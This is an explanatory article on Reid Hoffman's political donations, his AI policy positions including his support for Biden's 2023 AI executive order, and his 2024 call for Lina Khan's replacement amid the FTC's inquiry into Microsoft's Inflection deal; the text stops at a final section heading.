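# Reid Hoffman's AI policy positions and political engagement

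## Who is Reid Hoffman, and where does his political money go?

Reid Hoffman (born 1967) is an American entrepreneur and venture capitalist who co-founded the professional network LinkedIn. He was an early funder of OpenAI and is one of the largest donors to the Democratic Party. He supported President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, a set of instructions to federal agencies that Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. In 2024 he urged Kamala Harris to replace Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust and consumer protection law. Much of the argument about Hoffman concerns his financial interests in companies that such policies affect.

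Hoffman co-founded LinkedIn in 2003. Microsoft agreed to buy it in 2016 for $26.2 billion, and he joined Microsoft's board in March 2017. GeekWire (2026) reported that he served on the board's committee for environmental, social and public policy. He was among the first donors to OpenAI, led the investment in its for-profit arm through his family foundation, and sat on its board until March 2023, when he left, citing possible conflicts with his other AI interests. One of these was Inflection AI, a startup he had founded in 2022 with Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind. Microsoft later hired most of Inflection's staff. Another was Greylock Partners, the venture capital firm he joined in 2009. By May 2023 Hoffman and Greylock had invested in at least 37 AI companies, and the firm has a stake in Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In August 2023 he said he would not be a general partner in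 Greylock's future funds, though he stayed on as a venture partner. In January 2025 he and the cancer researcher Siddhartha Mukherjee launched his newest company, the drug-discovery startup Manas AI, with about $25 million.

He also cites Manas as his reason for leaving Microsoft's board. On June 2, 2026, he notified the company that he would not stand for re-election. "I think I need to get back to founder mode," he told Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in a video quoted in Bloomberg Law's *LinkedIn Co-Founder Reid Hoffman to Leave Microsoft’s Board* (2026). Microsoft stated in its filing that his decision was not due to any disagreement with management. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative shareholder group, had urged investors three years in a row to vote him out, partly over his political activities, but GeekWire noted that shareholders re-elected him each time.

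Hoffman was still a Microsoft director in the first week of December 2026, as he had been throughout the years of his heaviest political giving. Under the June notice, he was to stay on the board until the 2026 shareholder meeting. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft taps Stripe co-founder John Collison for its board*, confirmed from the October proxy statement that he leaves in December, and *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (Investor Advocates for Social Justice, 2026), a shareholder statement on a different matter, gives the meeting date as December 8.

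### How the giving grew

Most of Hoffman's seven- and eight-figure political gifts have gone to super PACs, which are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. By contrast, federal law let a person give a candidate for federal office at most $3,300 per election in the 2024 cycle, or $6,600 for a primary and a general election together.

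Ballotpedia's *Reid Hoffman*, using Federal Election Commission (FEC) records, lists contributions of over $1 million in each of the 2014 and 2016 cycles, over $9.9 million in 2018 and over $8 million in 2020. The increase in 2018 came after Trump's first victory, when Hoffman was also telling other technology executives to get involved in politics. *Reid Hoffman gives $10 million to pro-Talarico super PAC* (Habashy, 2026) reports that he had given roughly $77 million to candidates and committees from 2016 to the spring of 2026. If the two counts are comparable, about three quarters of that money came after the 2020 cycle.

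Even $77 million leaves a good deal out, because some of his political spending took forms other than campaign contributions. In 2018 he supplied half of the $35 million that started Alloy, a company set up so that Democratic campaigns and outside groups could legally exchange voter data. It closed in 2021. He helped fund the writer E. Jean Carroll's lawsuit against Trump for battery and defamation, in which a jury found Trump liable in May 2023 and awarded her $5 million. In 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that he had made a multimillion-dollar investment in Smartmatic, an election technology company that was suing several news outlets for defamation.

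The most damaging episode also involved money that went to an intermediary. In December 2018 the *New York Times* reported that $100,000 from Hoffman had paid for an experiment in the 2017 special election for a US Senate seat in Alabama. The experiment, known as Project Birmingham, borrowed disinformation tactics from Russian operations and aimed them at supporters of the Republican candidate, Roy Moore. Hoffman had funded American Engagement Technologies, which supported a separate firm that Facebook accused of "coordinated inauthentic" behavior, according to Ballotpedia. He apologized within the month and said he had not known what the group was doing. That is plausible, since two organizations stood between him and the work, but it also means he was paying for political experiments without knowing what they were, which is a fair criticism of a donor on this scale.

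The conservative Washington Examiner's *Meet Kamala Harris’s influential megadonors* (2024) makes a related complaint. It links Hoffman and the financier George Soros to the seed money for a "dark money" group, which does not disclose its donors and has ties to partisan websites that pose as local news outlets.

### Moderates and anti-Trump Republicans

Within the Democratic Party, Hoffman's donations tend to favor centrists. In 2022 he gave over $600,000 to Mainstream Democrats, a super PAC that backed two moderate members of Congress, Henry Cuellar and Kurt Schrader, in their primaries. LittleSis' *People Have Given To*, a running list of donations by people at Greylock, now lists his total to the group as $1.28 million. He has also said that he intends to fund "abundance" candidates, who want to remove rules and procedures that slow the building of things like housing and energy infrastructure.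 This deregulatory strand of Democratic politics is compatible with the views of a technology investor.

Hoffman has also funded Republicans, provided they opposed Trump. He gave $6.14 million to the Republican Accountability PAC, an anti-Trump committee and his second-largest super PAC recipient on the LittleSis list. He gave $250,000 to SFA Fund, the super PAC supporting Nikki Haley's run against Trump for the 2024 Republican nomination. LittleSis also records $518,000 to Women4Us, a super PAC of Republican women for Harris that registered in July 2024 and soon spent almost $370,000 on digital advertising. The Washington Examiner's *Reid Hoffman revealed as top donor of ‘GOP women’ PAC boosting Harris* noted that his name did not appear on the group's website. The gift was lawful and he met the disclosure requirements, but a voter who saw the ads was unlikely to guess that the group's main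 funder was a leading Democratic donor.

### The $7 million of 2024

Accounts of the 2024 election often say Hoffman gave $7 million, but they disagree about who received it. Some describe it as money for Harris's campaign. Egan reported in *LinkedIn billionaire is going all-in on Kamala Harris* (CNN, July 2024) that it went to the leading super PAC supporting Biden and then Harris, while Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) called the recipient "a leading PAC backing Democrats."

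Hoffman gave at least $10 million to Future Forward, the main super PAC on the Democratic side of the 2024 presidential race. The Washington Examiner found in FEC filings that he gave $6 million in March 2024 and another $4 million across April and June. LittleSis lists $10.25 million for the same committee, and Habashy describes a $10 million gift from 2026 as only slightly smaller than what he gave the pro-Harris super PAC. A $7 million figure was probably an earlier running total.

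The contribution limits also indicate that the $7 million did not go to the campaign itself, since a check that size would have exceeded the legal maximum more than a thousand times over. Hoffman also gave to joint fundraising committees, which can accept larger checks because they divide the money among a candidate and party organizations, keeping each share within its own limit. But even such a committee could not have taken $7 million from one person for one campaign. His influence through Future Forward was limited because Harris's staff could not legally direct how it spent his money, and his $10 million was only about 2% of the $534 million it raised in the cycle, according to ProPublica's *Ff Pac*. All of the $10 million arrived before Biden withdrew in July, so Hoffman gave it to help re-elect Biden, and Harris inherited the benefit.

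State campaign finance rules can be quite different from federal ones. Virginia sets no limit on gifts to candidates, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, so Hoffman could give large sums directly to a campaign there. He gave Abigail Spanberger's campaign for governor $250,000 in November 2023 and $100,000 in January 2025, according to *Spanberger for Governor*, VPAP's page of state campaign finance data. The campaign's own *Large Contribution Report* (2025) also lists the second gift. The total is small compared with the Future Forward money, but it is more than fifty times what federal law would have allowed him to give directly to a candidate.

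### Texas and the 2026 midterms

Hoffman's largest known commitment of the 2026 midterms was to James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the US Senate in Texas. He gave Lone Star Rising, the main super PAC supporting Talarico, $500,000 in January, $1 million in February and $10 million in June. Habashy found that the June donation made up nearly 80% of what the group raised that quarter. Lone Star Rising PAC's *FEC Form 3X* (2026) lists $30.9 million in receipts for the year through September 30. Hoffman's $11.5 million was at least 37% of that total, whereas at Future Forward he had been one large donor among many.

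The gift was awkward for Talarico, who was campaigning against big money in politics. His primary opponent, Representative Jasmine Crockett, had already attacked him for accepting help from billionaires and dark money groups. Talarico's spokesperson answered that the campaign "has no control over contributions to any super PAC," which is legally true but does not address whether he welcomed the help.

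Republicans had a far bigger donor in the same race, Elon Musk. He gave $158 million to the main outside group for Senate Republicans, which then advertised heavily in Texas for Talarico's opponent, Ken Paxton (Birenbaum and Serrano, 2026, *Elon Musk gave $158 million to Senate GOP group helping Paxton*). That is almost fourteen times Hoffman's total for Lone Star Rising, although Musk's money went to a national group and may not all have gone to Texas. The imbalance fits a longer trend. Brunet (2026), in *Big Changes to Makeup of the Biggest Midterm Donors*, compared the top 40 midterm donors since the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* ruling and found more money, more of it for Republicans, and less disclosure.

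### The AI industry's super PACs

The 2026 midterms were also the first in which AI companies and their investors spent heavily on their own behalf. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted over $180 million in gifts to industry-affiliated super PACs and dark money groups from AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and a handful of individuals. The best-known recipient is Leading the Future, a super PAC whose backers want to stop states from writing their own AI rules. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz put in $25 million, leaving the group with over $51 million on hand in April. Public First Action, which has funding from Anthropic, opposes Leading the Future and backs candidates who favor stronger AI safeguards.

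There is no known record of a gift from Hoffman to either one. The Campaign Legal Center singles out four individuals: Andreessen, Horowitz, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. A gift from Hoffman is still possible, since part of the industry's money moves through groups that don't have to name their donors. His closest known connection is indirect. Greylock owns part of Anthropic, which funds Public First Action.

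If Hoffman did stay out, he may not have missed much. Crypto and AI super PACs spent $250 million on the midterms, and *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that most of the money spent in competitive races went to candidates who lost. The super PACs' unbeaten records came from races that were never in doubt.

Andreessen and Horowitz gave to a committee that exists to change AI policy, so the purpose of their gift is plain. The Hoffman-funded committees discussed above exist to elect Democrats, help moderates win primaries, or defeat Trump, not to change AI policy. Anyone who thinks he gives to shape AI law has to argue from the access and goodwill that major party donors gain. That concern is reasonable, but it is much harder to demonstrate from campaign filings.

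In October 2026 Hoffman, who had given $10 million to one super PAC four months earlier, called for getting money out of politics and was accused of inconsistency. He had supported that goal before. In 2014 he contributed to Mayday PAC, a super PAC founded to elect candidates who would reduce the power of super PACs. Ballotpedia and LittleSis both put that gift at $1 million, though a figure of $150,000 also circulates. Wanting limits that bind everyone is consistent with continuing to donate while others do, particularly when the other side has a donor like Musk. But that defense works best for general elections. Hoffman gave his first $1.5 million for Talarico in January and February, when the opponent was Crockett, a fellow Democrat, and the candidates Mainstream Democrats opposed in the 2022 primaries were also Democrats.

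## What AI regulation does he support, and why did he back Biden's executive order?

Hoffman wants governments to monitor AI, test it for specific dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and hold developers liable for harms they could have prevented. He does not want governments to halt its development. He took that position in 2023, when he backed Biden's executive order, and has kept most of it since, although by 2026 he was writing that AI poses a genuine risk of human extinction.

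### The case against waiting

Hoffman starts with AI's benefits. In a PBS interview, he said people should want a round-the-clock medical assistant on every smartphone "as urgently as possible," and he called it essentially doable already. If he is right, every year of a pause would harm people by leaving them without care they could have had, even though nobody could identify who they were.

He also thinks people mostly discover dangers by using a technology. In September 2023, he told a London audience that people had made cars despite knowing little about seat belts and crumple zones, and that if they had refused to drive until they had both, they would have arrived that day by horse and carriage (Prakash, *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman dismisses calls to halt AI development*, 2023). He repeated the comparison in December, saying that people should pay attention to the risks but that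 the important thing was to "not fumble the future" (Sternlicht, *Reid Hoffman, the cofounder of LinkedIn, says not to ‘fumble the future’*, 2023).

Finally, he expects AI to become safer as it advances. He argued in London that larger models are more sophisticated and therefore safer, and he often points out that defenders can use the same tools as attackers.

The history of seat belts only partly supports him. People did learn about crashes by driving, but the United States did not require belts in new cars until 1968, decades after cars became common. The comparison is a good argument for releasing a technology before it is perfect, but not for leaving the fixes to manufacturers, which Hoffman doesn't argue for.

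In his London remarks, he criticized a March 2023 open letter, signed by Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio among others, that called for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced systems. Hoffman, whose startup Inflection had raised $1.3 billion that June, called the idea "foolish" and "anti-humanist." He argued that a pause would delay the benefits, and that it would not work because a letter does not make everyone stop. The letter addressed the second objection by calling on governments to impose a moratorium if companies would not pause by themselves, but no single government could have imposed one on the whole world.

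*Superagency*, the book he published with the writer Greg Beato in January 2025, makes the same case at length. It favors "iterative deployment," OpenAI's practice of releasing a system in stages and correcting it after seeing how people use and misuse it. The book argues that wide access gives the public influence over AI, because users expose its faults and show developers what they value. When an interviewer for Fortune (2025) suggested that society could decide together whether to build such systems, Hoffman said he had never seen that happen. He argued that companies have a right to offer products and people have a right to adopt them, so AI will get built, and the useful work is steering it. He acknowledged that cigarettes and opioids are harder cases, which is a large concession because his critics think some AI systems belong in that category. Consumer choice also does little for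 people who never chose the product, such as the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack.

### The rules he proposed

In a May 2023 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, *Reid Hoffman on the Possibilities of AI (Ep. 183)* (Conversations with Tyler), Hoffman gave an unusually detailed account of the rules he wants. He proposed an extensive set of safety tests, including attempts to get a model to help build a bomb. Developers would be responsible if their models caused harms that the tests covered, and individual users would be responsible for other harms. He added that developers should also be liable wherever they are much better placed than users to prevent a harm, as when an assistant books a vacation without asking for confirmation.

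A lot would depend on who writes the tests, and Hoffman did not tell Cowen who would. A narrow set of tests would leave developers with little liability, and even a broad set could cover only dangers that somebody had already thought of.

He was more cautious about AI that acts on its own. He said every system should have a person who provisionally owns it and answers for what it does. If someone had released a self-evolving bot, he would want people to "capture it or kill it today." Cowen objected that owners can disappear, for instance when a company goes bankrupt or a bot comes from abroad. Hoffman agreed that ownerless bots were technically possible but thought society should not give them legal rights or simply let them operate.

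When asked which agency should be in charge, Hoffman chose the Department of Commerce and its standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), with some attention from national security officials. He had already advised Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, that the "slow down" narrative was dangerous and that they should concentrate on bad actors. Biden's order gave Commerce a central role five months later.

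### What the 2023 order required

The administration began in July 2023 with voluntary commitments from seven companies on safety testing and security. The companies included Inflection, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which had close ties to Hoffman.

The AI order Biden signed in October 2023 added legal duties for the developers of the largest models. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense, including the power to demand information. Until Commerce wrote its own definition, the duties applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers had to tell the government about their training plans and how they protected their models from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or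 cause harm. NIST was to write guidelines for this testing, and Commerce set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST to carry out much of the work.

The order did not require companies to get a license or pass a test before releasing a model. A developer whose red team got dangerous biological advice out of a model had to report that result, but the reporting rule did not forbid the release. Hoffman probably supported the order so warmly mainly because it gave officials information about the most powerful systems without stopping anyone from building them.

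In October 2023, before Biden issued the order, Hoffman and his Inflection co-founder Mustafa Suleyman urged the government to regulate powerful AI but opposed any pause, according to Axios' *Inflection AI founders on Trump, Twitter and Pi*. In November he described himself as "a 95%-98% supporter" of the order. Newcomer's *Cerebral Valley* (2023) reports that he endorsed its reporting and red-teaming provisions and the voluntary commitments, which he thought the government might eventually enforce through the Defense Production Act. He objected to having the FTC watch the AI industry for anticompetitive conduct.

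Hoffman also met Biden privately in San Francisco that fall. In *Inside Reid Hoffman's meeting with President Biden*, an episode of his podcast Masters of Scale, he said that Biden did not pretend to be an expert and mostly wanted to know what AI would do for ordinary people's jobs, families and schools. He praised the administration for first pressing companies for commitments, then asking universities and others what was missing, then coordinating the agencies, and only then issuing an executive order, which it did not present as final. He also liked that officials had learned from Britain, which had set up its own safety institute.

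Officials who know less about a technology than its makers have good reason to ask the makers first. But this process also makes the companies' own promises the starting point for the rules, which is how regulatory capture, where an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit, can begin. Hoffman, who called the process a masterclass, had founded one of the companies that made the promises and sat on the board of another.

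In October 2023 Marc Andreessen published a "techno-optimist" manifesto that Newcomer describes as denigrating the very idea of government oversight. Hoffman replied that he was a techno-optimist too, and half-joked that Andreessen had borrowed liberally from his writing without credit. But he called it "kind of dumb" to think a major technology could have no bad side effects, and noted that all his AI projects had safety teams. The two men disagree much more about oversight than about speed. Andreessen claims in the manifesto that slowing AI will cause deaths, which is close to Hoffman's argument about delay.

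Hoffman praised the order again in April 2025, after Trump had revoked it. Capelouto (2025), in *Railing against ‘woke AI’ hurts American success, Reid Hoffman says*, reported that he said bioterrorism and cybercrime deserved more attention than a model's political tilt. The revocation showed that his preferred kind of regulation was fragile, because a president can undo another president's order by signing a new one.

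Discretion also creates a risk that a later administration will use its powers unfairly. In 2023, Axios asked Hoffman whether he would still want regulation if an administration he opposed enforced it. He answered with a joke about being worried by things that resemble "orange fungus." By June 2026, the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models over security concerns. In Masters of Scale's *Reid Hoffman says the AI race is not a cage match*, he called this broadly bad news because he saw no principle or predictability in singling out one company. He still thought the government should intervene against major cyber and bioterrorism threats when necessary.

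### "AI for All Americans"

*AI for All Americans*, Hoffman's essay of September 16, 2026, gives his current position. It says that existential risk is real and that many experts are debating it in good faith. It also praises a recent proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow advances in the most powerful models, place independent evaluators inside the labs and coordinate government safety requirements. Hoffman, an investor in Anthropic and OpenAI, calls the proposal a serious attempt to reconcile safety with technological leadership and welcomes Sam Altman's support for it. But he objects that an agreement on pace would still leave open how the benefits reach ordinary Americans.

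The essay therefore proposes a "dual mandate" of prosperity for the many and American leadership in AI, achieved while keeping Americans safe. Safety is in effect a third goal, and the three can conflict. For example, a slowdown that made the public safer might shrink the American lead over China.

He rejects a complete moratorium because he thinks it would require unrealistic global cooperation, and that if only well-intentioned developers stopped, power would shift to less accountable ones, including China. He made the same argument in more insulting terms against the 2023 letter. It also applies, with less force, to the slowdown he praises, since a rival that kept going would gain on American companies that slowed down.

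Less than three months later, he sounded less open to any slowdown. After a conference on December 7, Lichtenberg (2026), in *Reid Hoffman predicts a ‘cyber hurricane’ next year*, paraphrased him, writing that Hoffman "doesn't want anyone to slow down." Hoffman's own remark was narrower. He said people hope that slowing down will let them predict the future perfectly, but it won't.

The two statements can fit together. Amodei's plan would have outsiders examine models and governments set requirements, and neither task depends on perfect foresight, so someone could support the whole plan and still think that slowing down is useless for forecasting. But then Hoffman's December remark would be a reply to an argument that few people make. The 2023 letter, too, called for a pause so that developers could agree on safety protocols. More likely, Hoffman approves of the evaluators and the negotiations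 but is lukewarm about slowing down. In December he wanted more computing power and effort to go into cyber defense, which would change the kind of AI development rather than reduce it.

### Data centers and free assistants

Hoffman applies the dual mandate most concretely to data centers. He thinks the communities that will live beside one should decide whether it gets built and on what terms, with local governments negotiating in public. In his view, residents are right to reject a deal in which a company asks for a thirty-year tax abatement and a nondisclosure agreement and leaves them paying for new transmission lines.

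He described his terms to the *Washington Post* the same week. According to a Russian news agency's summary of the interview, ПРАЙМ's *Сооснователь LinkedIn призвал власти сосредоточиться на пользе ИИ* (2026), he wants legally binding benefits for residents, including lower electricity bills, guaranteed jobs, tax relief, investment in roads and other infrastructure, and protection from noise and damage to air and water. He also raised the idea of free AI assistants to help Americans with health care, education and legal questions. The summary does not mention who would pay for these assistants, which matters because Hoffman is an investor in the companies that could supply them.

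Hoffman also supported other ways to spread the gains from AI. In February 2025 he signed an open letter calling for public datasets and incentives to develop small AI models. *LinkedIn cofounder Reid Hoffman, Hugging Face CEO Clement Delangue sign open letter* (Kahn, 2025) described it as a call for AI "public goods." In June 2026 he supported an American sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, with stakes in AI companies. He wanted the fund to buy shares at the latest market price, preferably without compulsion, and called simply taking a percentage of the companies alarming and destructive.

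Hoffman has contradicted himself on electricity costs. Semafor's *Reid Hoffman says AI is going to be blamed* (2026) reported that he said in April 2026 that rising costs had "no correlation" with data centers. In his September essay, he mocks "accelerationists" for saying much the same thing and says data centers have raised costs by 20% in places like New Jersey. He may have been thinking of national prices in April and local ones in September, but his April wording didn't distinguish between them.

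He has consistently opposed blanket bans. In Masters of Scale's *AI’s new tune, Davos & the need for CEO courage*, he called Senator Bernie Sanders's opposition to data centers "stupid" and said it would hand the economic benefit to Canada. In the September essay, he is more polite but also warns that a town gives up possible jobs and tax revenue if it blocks a project without negotiating.

The November 2026 elections are some evidence against that warning. Voters sided against data centers by 43 to 1, according to the tally in *Tech giants turn to cash, concessions for AI rebrand* (Curi, 2026), and the industry responded by preparing better offers. A community's bargaining power comes from its ability to refuse, so a credible ban may get residents the terms Hoffman wants for them.

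### State laws and the July 2026 statement

Although Hoffman was a prominent supporter of the 2023 AI order, he has no known public position on SB 1047, the 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests for the most powerful models. Fortune (2024) quoted the bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, calling it a "light-touch bill" that built on the order. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

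Hoffman's general views do not show what he thought of California's SB 1047. R Street's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) objected that the bill regulated the development of models, and someone who prefers to find and fix harms in use might well agree. But Biden's executive order, which Hoffman backed, also placed duties on developers during training. His position on SB 53, the narrower transparency law that California adopted in 2025, is also unclear.

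Hoffman also has no known statement on preemption, the use of federal law to override state AI laws, which came under active debate in Congress with the Great American AI Act. The act's preemption clause would last three years, compared with ten in an earlier proposal. Weinberg's *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug* argues that even three years is too long, because states acting independently come up with ideas that a single regulator would miss. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) accuses AI companies and their investors of promoting the opposite view, that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. Hoffman is one of these investors, but that isn't evidence that he shares the view. His support for local control of data centers also says little about his position on preemption, because a data center particularly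 burdens its neighbors, while a model is the same product in every state.

In July 2026 more than 200 economists and technology figures called for new incentives, guardrails and institutions to steer AI. The technology executives and investors Deutscher (2026) names in *Prominent economists, tech executives call for new regulatory approach to AI* include Eric Schmidt and Vinod Khosla but not Hoffman. He is not known to have commented on the statement. Its language is close to that of his September essay, so his absence from a short list of names is weak evidence that he disagrees.

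### Objections from both sides

People who want stricter rules can accept nearly everything Hoffman says about cars and still reject his conclusion. Engineers can study the wreck after a car crash kills a few people, but nobody could learn from a catastrophe that killed most of humanity. An engineered pandemic could kill millions before anyone corrected the AI model that helped make it. Hoffman now accepts that existential risk is real, so he needs to explain why learning from use would catch such dangers in time. According to ПРАЙМ, he answers that AI can also strengthen cyber defenses and speed up vaccine development. That helps, but a vaccine takes months to manufacture and distribute even if AI designs it in a day.

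Critics also doubt that commitments without penalties will hold. After the SB 1047 veto, Michigan Public (2024) quoted Wiener's complaint that companies building extremely powerful technology faced "no binding restrictions" from US policymakers. Bishop (2026), in *‘I am very concerned’*, reports that Bill Gates, an early backer of Inflection, said in August 2026 that the industry was crossing safety lines it had once promised to respect, and called for new national and global institutions. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni and the physicist Max Tegmark disagree about how dangerous AI is but agree that corporate self-regulation won't work, according to *Etzioni on AI* (Etzioni, 2026). Hoffman can fairly reply that he also supported mandatory reporting and developer liability, but the reporting requirement was gone within fifteen months.

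Reason Foundation's *A moratorium on state laws targeting AI would safeguard innovation* argues that governments should enforce existing laws and objects to singling out large AI developers for transparency rules. The 2023 AI order singled them out by using a computing threshold. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that smaller, specialized models could be as dangerous as large ones, or more so. A size threshold misses these models unless the rules cover them separately, as the order did for biology. Hoffman's liability proposal avoids much of this problem because it depends on how a model performs in tests, not on how much computing power was used to train it.

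Opponents of regulation can also use Hoffman's complaint about the treatment of Anthropic to support their case. Powers that seem sensible under a president he trusts pass to the next president, who may use them against companies that president dislikes. Hoffman wants oversight to be principled and predictable, but an executive order cannot guarantee either after the president who signed it leaves office.

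## Why did he want Lina Khan replaced, and did he have a conflict of interest?

Hoffman praised Biden's AI order in November 2023, except that he did not want the FTC monitoring the AI industry for anticompetitive conduct. Eight months later he said on CNN that he hoped Harris would replace the agency's chair, Lina Khan. He thought her policy on mergers was discouraging investment in startups. He also had a conflict of interest, because the FTC was investigating a deal between Microsoft, where he was a director, and Inflection, which he had co-founded.

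### The competition clause

In 2023, Hoffman's reason was that he saw no competition problem to solve. "Startups are not being impeded right now," he told the journalist Eric Newcomer. When Newcomer pointed out that OpenAI and the largest technology companies appeared to dominate the field, Hoffman replied, "I don't think it constrains competition on any level." Hoffman had ties to both OpenAI and Microsoft.

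The clause Hoffman disliked was mild. In the text published in the Federal Register (2023), Biden wrote that the FTC "is encouraged to consider, as it deems appropriate, whether to exercise" its existing powers to ensure fair competition in AI and to protect consumers and workers. Biden encouraged the FTC instead of instructing it because it is an independent agency. He did instruct the heads of agencies that were writing AI policy to promote competition, for instance by "addressing risks arising from concentrated control of key inputs," which in AI include advanced chips and cloud computing.

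Khan could have done everything in the clause without Biden's encouragement, so Hoffman was really objecting to antitrust scrutiny of AI at that stage. He had a point about startups, since investors were putting a lot of money into them in 2023. But that is a weak reason not to monitor the industry, because an agency would notice a change by monitoring.

### What the FTC was investigating

Under Khan, the FTC tried and failed to block Microsoft's $69 billion purchase of the video game company Activision Blizzard. In January 2024 the agency began a study of the money that Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had put into OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC (2025) released the staff report on January 17, 2025, in the last days of Khan's chairmanship. In mid-2024 the FTC also reached an agreement with the Justice Department that cleared the way for investigations of Microsoft,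 OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Quartz.

The inquiry closest to Hoffman concerned Inflection. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all of the startup's team, including Hoffman's co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and licensed its technology. David Dayen, executive editor of the progressive magazine The American Prospect, reported that Microsoft paid Inflection $650 million and did not notify antitrust authorities of a merger. By June the FTC had opened an investigation into whether Microsoft had structured the deal to avoid a government review.

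American law makes that possible. Companies must notify the government before they complete a large purchase of another company's shares or assets, and then wait while officials examine it. Hiring people doesn't count as such a purchase, and a non-exclusive license usually doesn't either, because the seller keeps the technology and can license it to others. A buyer can therefore take over an AI startup's staff and their knowledge, which are most of what makes it valuable, while the startup survives as a separate company. The FTC can still investigate afterwards, but by then the staff have moved.

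Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) could disregard the deal's form because the test in UK law is whether two "enterprises" have ceased to be distinct. According to the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision*, an enterprise can be a group of employees and their know-how if they allow a business activity to continue. Inflection's team had continued its consumer AI plans at Microsoft, so the CMA ruled the deal a merger.

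The CMA then cleared the deal on September 4, 2024, seven weeks after formally opening its inquiry. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had a very small share of UK visits to such tools and had struggled to keep users. Pi's selling point was emotional intelligence, but rivals told the CMA that this put little pressure on them and that they could easily copy Pi's features. The CMA cleared the deal because Inflection was a weak competitor. The decision supports Hoffman's view that a big company can absorb an AI startup without harming competition, but it would not help a company that wanted to buy a strong competitor.

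The lawyer Ronan Scanlan, in remarks republished by the law firm Steptoe (2024), warned that the ruling might require a vast number of companies to check whether hiring staff counts as a merger.

CNN confirmed in June 2024 that the FTC was investigating the Inflection deal, but there is no known record since then of the agency suing over the deal, settling with Microsoft or closing the case.

### "Waging war is not"

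In late July 2024, days after Biden left the race, Hoffman told CNN that Khan was "a person who is not helping America" and that he hoped Harris would replace her. "Antitrust is fine…Waging war is not," he said, adding that Khan was acting "outside the scope" of her job.

The FTC's record is hard to reconcile with the word "war." *The Wrath at Khan* (Beam, Ferguson and colleagues, 2024) found that the agency hadn't begun challenging a drastically larger share of mergers. The agency had changed which mergers it fought and become more willing to go to trial instead of settling. Some of its cases had support from both parties. That same month, its Republican and Democratic commissioners voted unanimously to block the mattress maker Tempur Sealy from buying the retailer Mattress Firm, Egan reported. Khan lost two early merger cases, but losing in court doesn't necessarily mean a regulator has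 exceeded her authority. Hoffman had a stronger argument if he meant that she wanted to deter deals as well as win cases, since her willingness to litigate made large companies think harder about acquisitions.

Barry Diller, the chairman of the media company IAC, joined in a day later, calling Khan a "dope" on CNBC and saying he would lobby Harris to drop her. He soon took back the insult but, according to Drop Site News' *Kamala Faces Her First Political Test*, told CNN that she was smart but "overreaches in disrupting sensible business combinations." By then, CNN had reported that the FTC had several open investigations into IAC.

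### The backlash

Senator Bernie Sanders condemned Hoffman's "arrogance" and said billionaires should not tell candidates whom to keep. Common Dreams (2024) reported that he also cited the episode as a reason to overturn *Citizens United*. Faiz Shakir, who advises Sanders and started the news site More Perfect Union, said Hoffman was deliberately splitting the voters Harris needed to win. Khan also had defenders well beyond the left, including Jacky Rosen, a centrist senator in a difficult re-election race, and several unions. The Grab Your Wallet Alliance, an advocacy group with Hoffman among its major funders, publicly broke with him.

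Some of these critics said he had "demanded" that Harris fire Khan. He had said he hoped she would, and he told CNN that he had not pressed Harris directly. Still, the campaign is likely to take it seriously when such a large donor states a hope on national television.

On August 8, two dozen consumer organizations urged Harris and Trump in a letter to keep Khan. The organizations, with the Consumer Federation of America (2024) as first signatory, praised her work on hidden fees, children's privacy, scams against older people and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. They mentioned mergers only in passing. Hoffman could accept nearly all of the letter and still want a different merger policy. By then he had credited Khan for her work on junk fees and on noncompete agreements, which stop employees from moving to a rival. But a president chooses one chair for the whole agency, so if Harris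 had replaced Khan over mergers, she would have put the consumer work at risk too.

Other donors made the same request in private, naming Khan repeatedly at fundraisers and on calls with Harris's staff, according to *Billionaire donors want Kamala Harris to get rid of the regulators* (Mohsin, Gillespie and Basak, 2024). The article's sources thought it unlikely that anyone was withholding money over the issue. Many of these donors were annoyed with Hoffman and Diller, because after their public remarks Harris could not change the FTC's leadership without appearing to obey billionaires.

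Harris never took a public position on replacing Khan. An aide said there had been "no policy discussions" about it, and noted that Harris had been the presumptive nominee for only three days. An unnamed donor told the *New York Times* that Harris had privately expressed skepticism about Khan's broad view of antitrust powers. But Khan said in September that she had received no sign that Harris would not want her, and compared the FTC's work to Harris's record as a prosecutor (Ma, 2024, *FTC Chair Lina Khan sees parallels in Kamala Harris's record*).

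Harris could have replaced Khan as chair without firing her. Federal law let a president remove an FTC commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but it let the president name a different commissioner as chair. Khan's term was due to expire in September 2024, and after that she could stay only until the Senate confirmed a successor.

### "I separate my role as a donor and expert"

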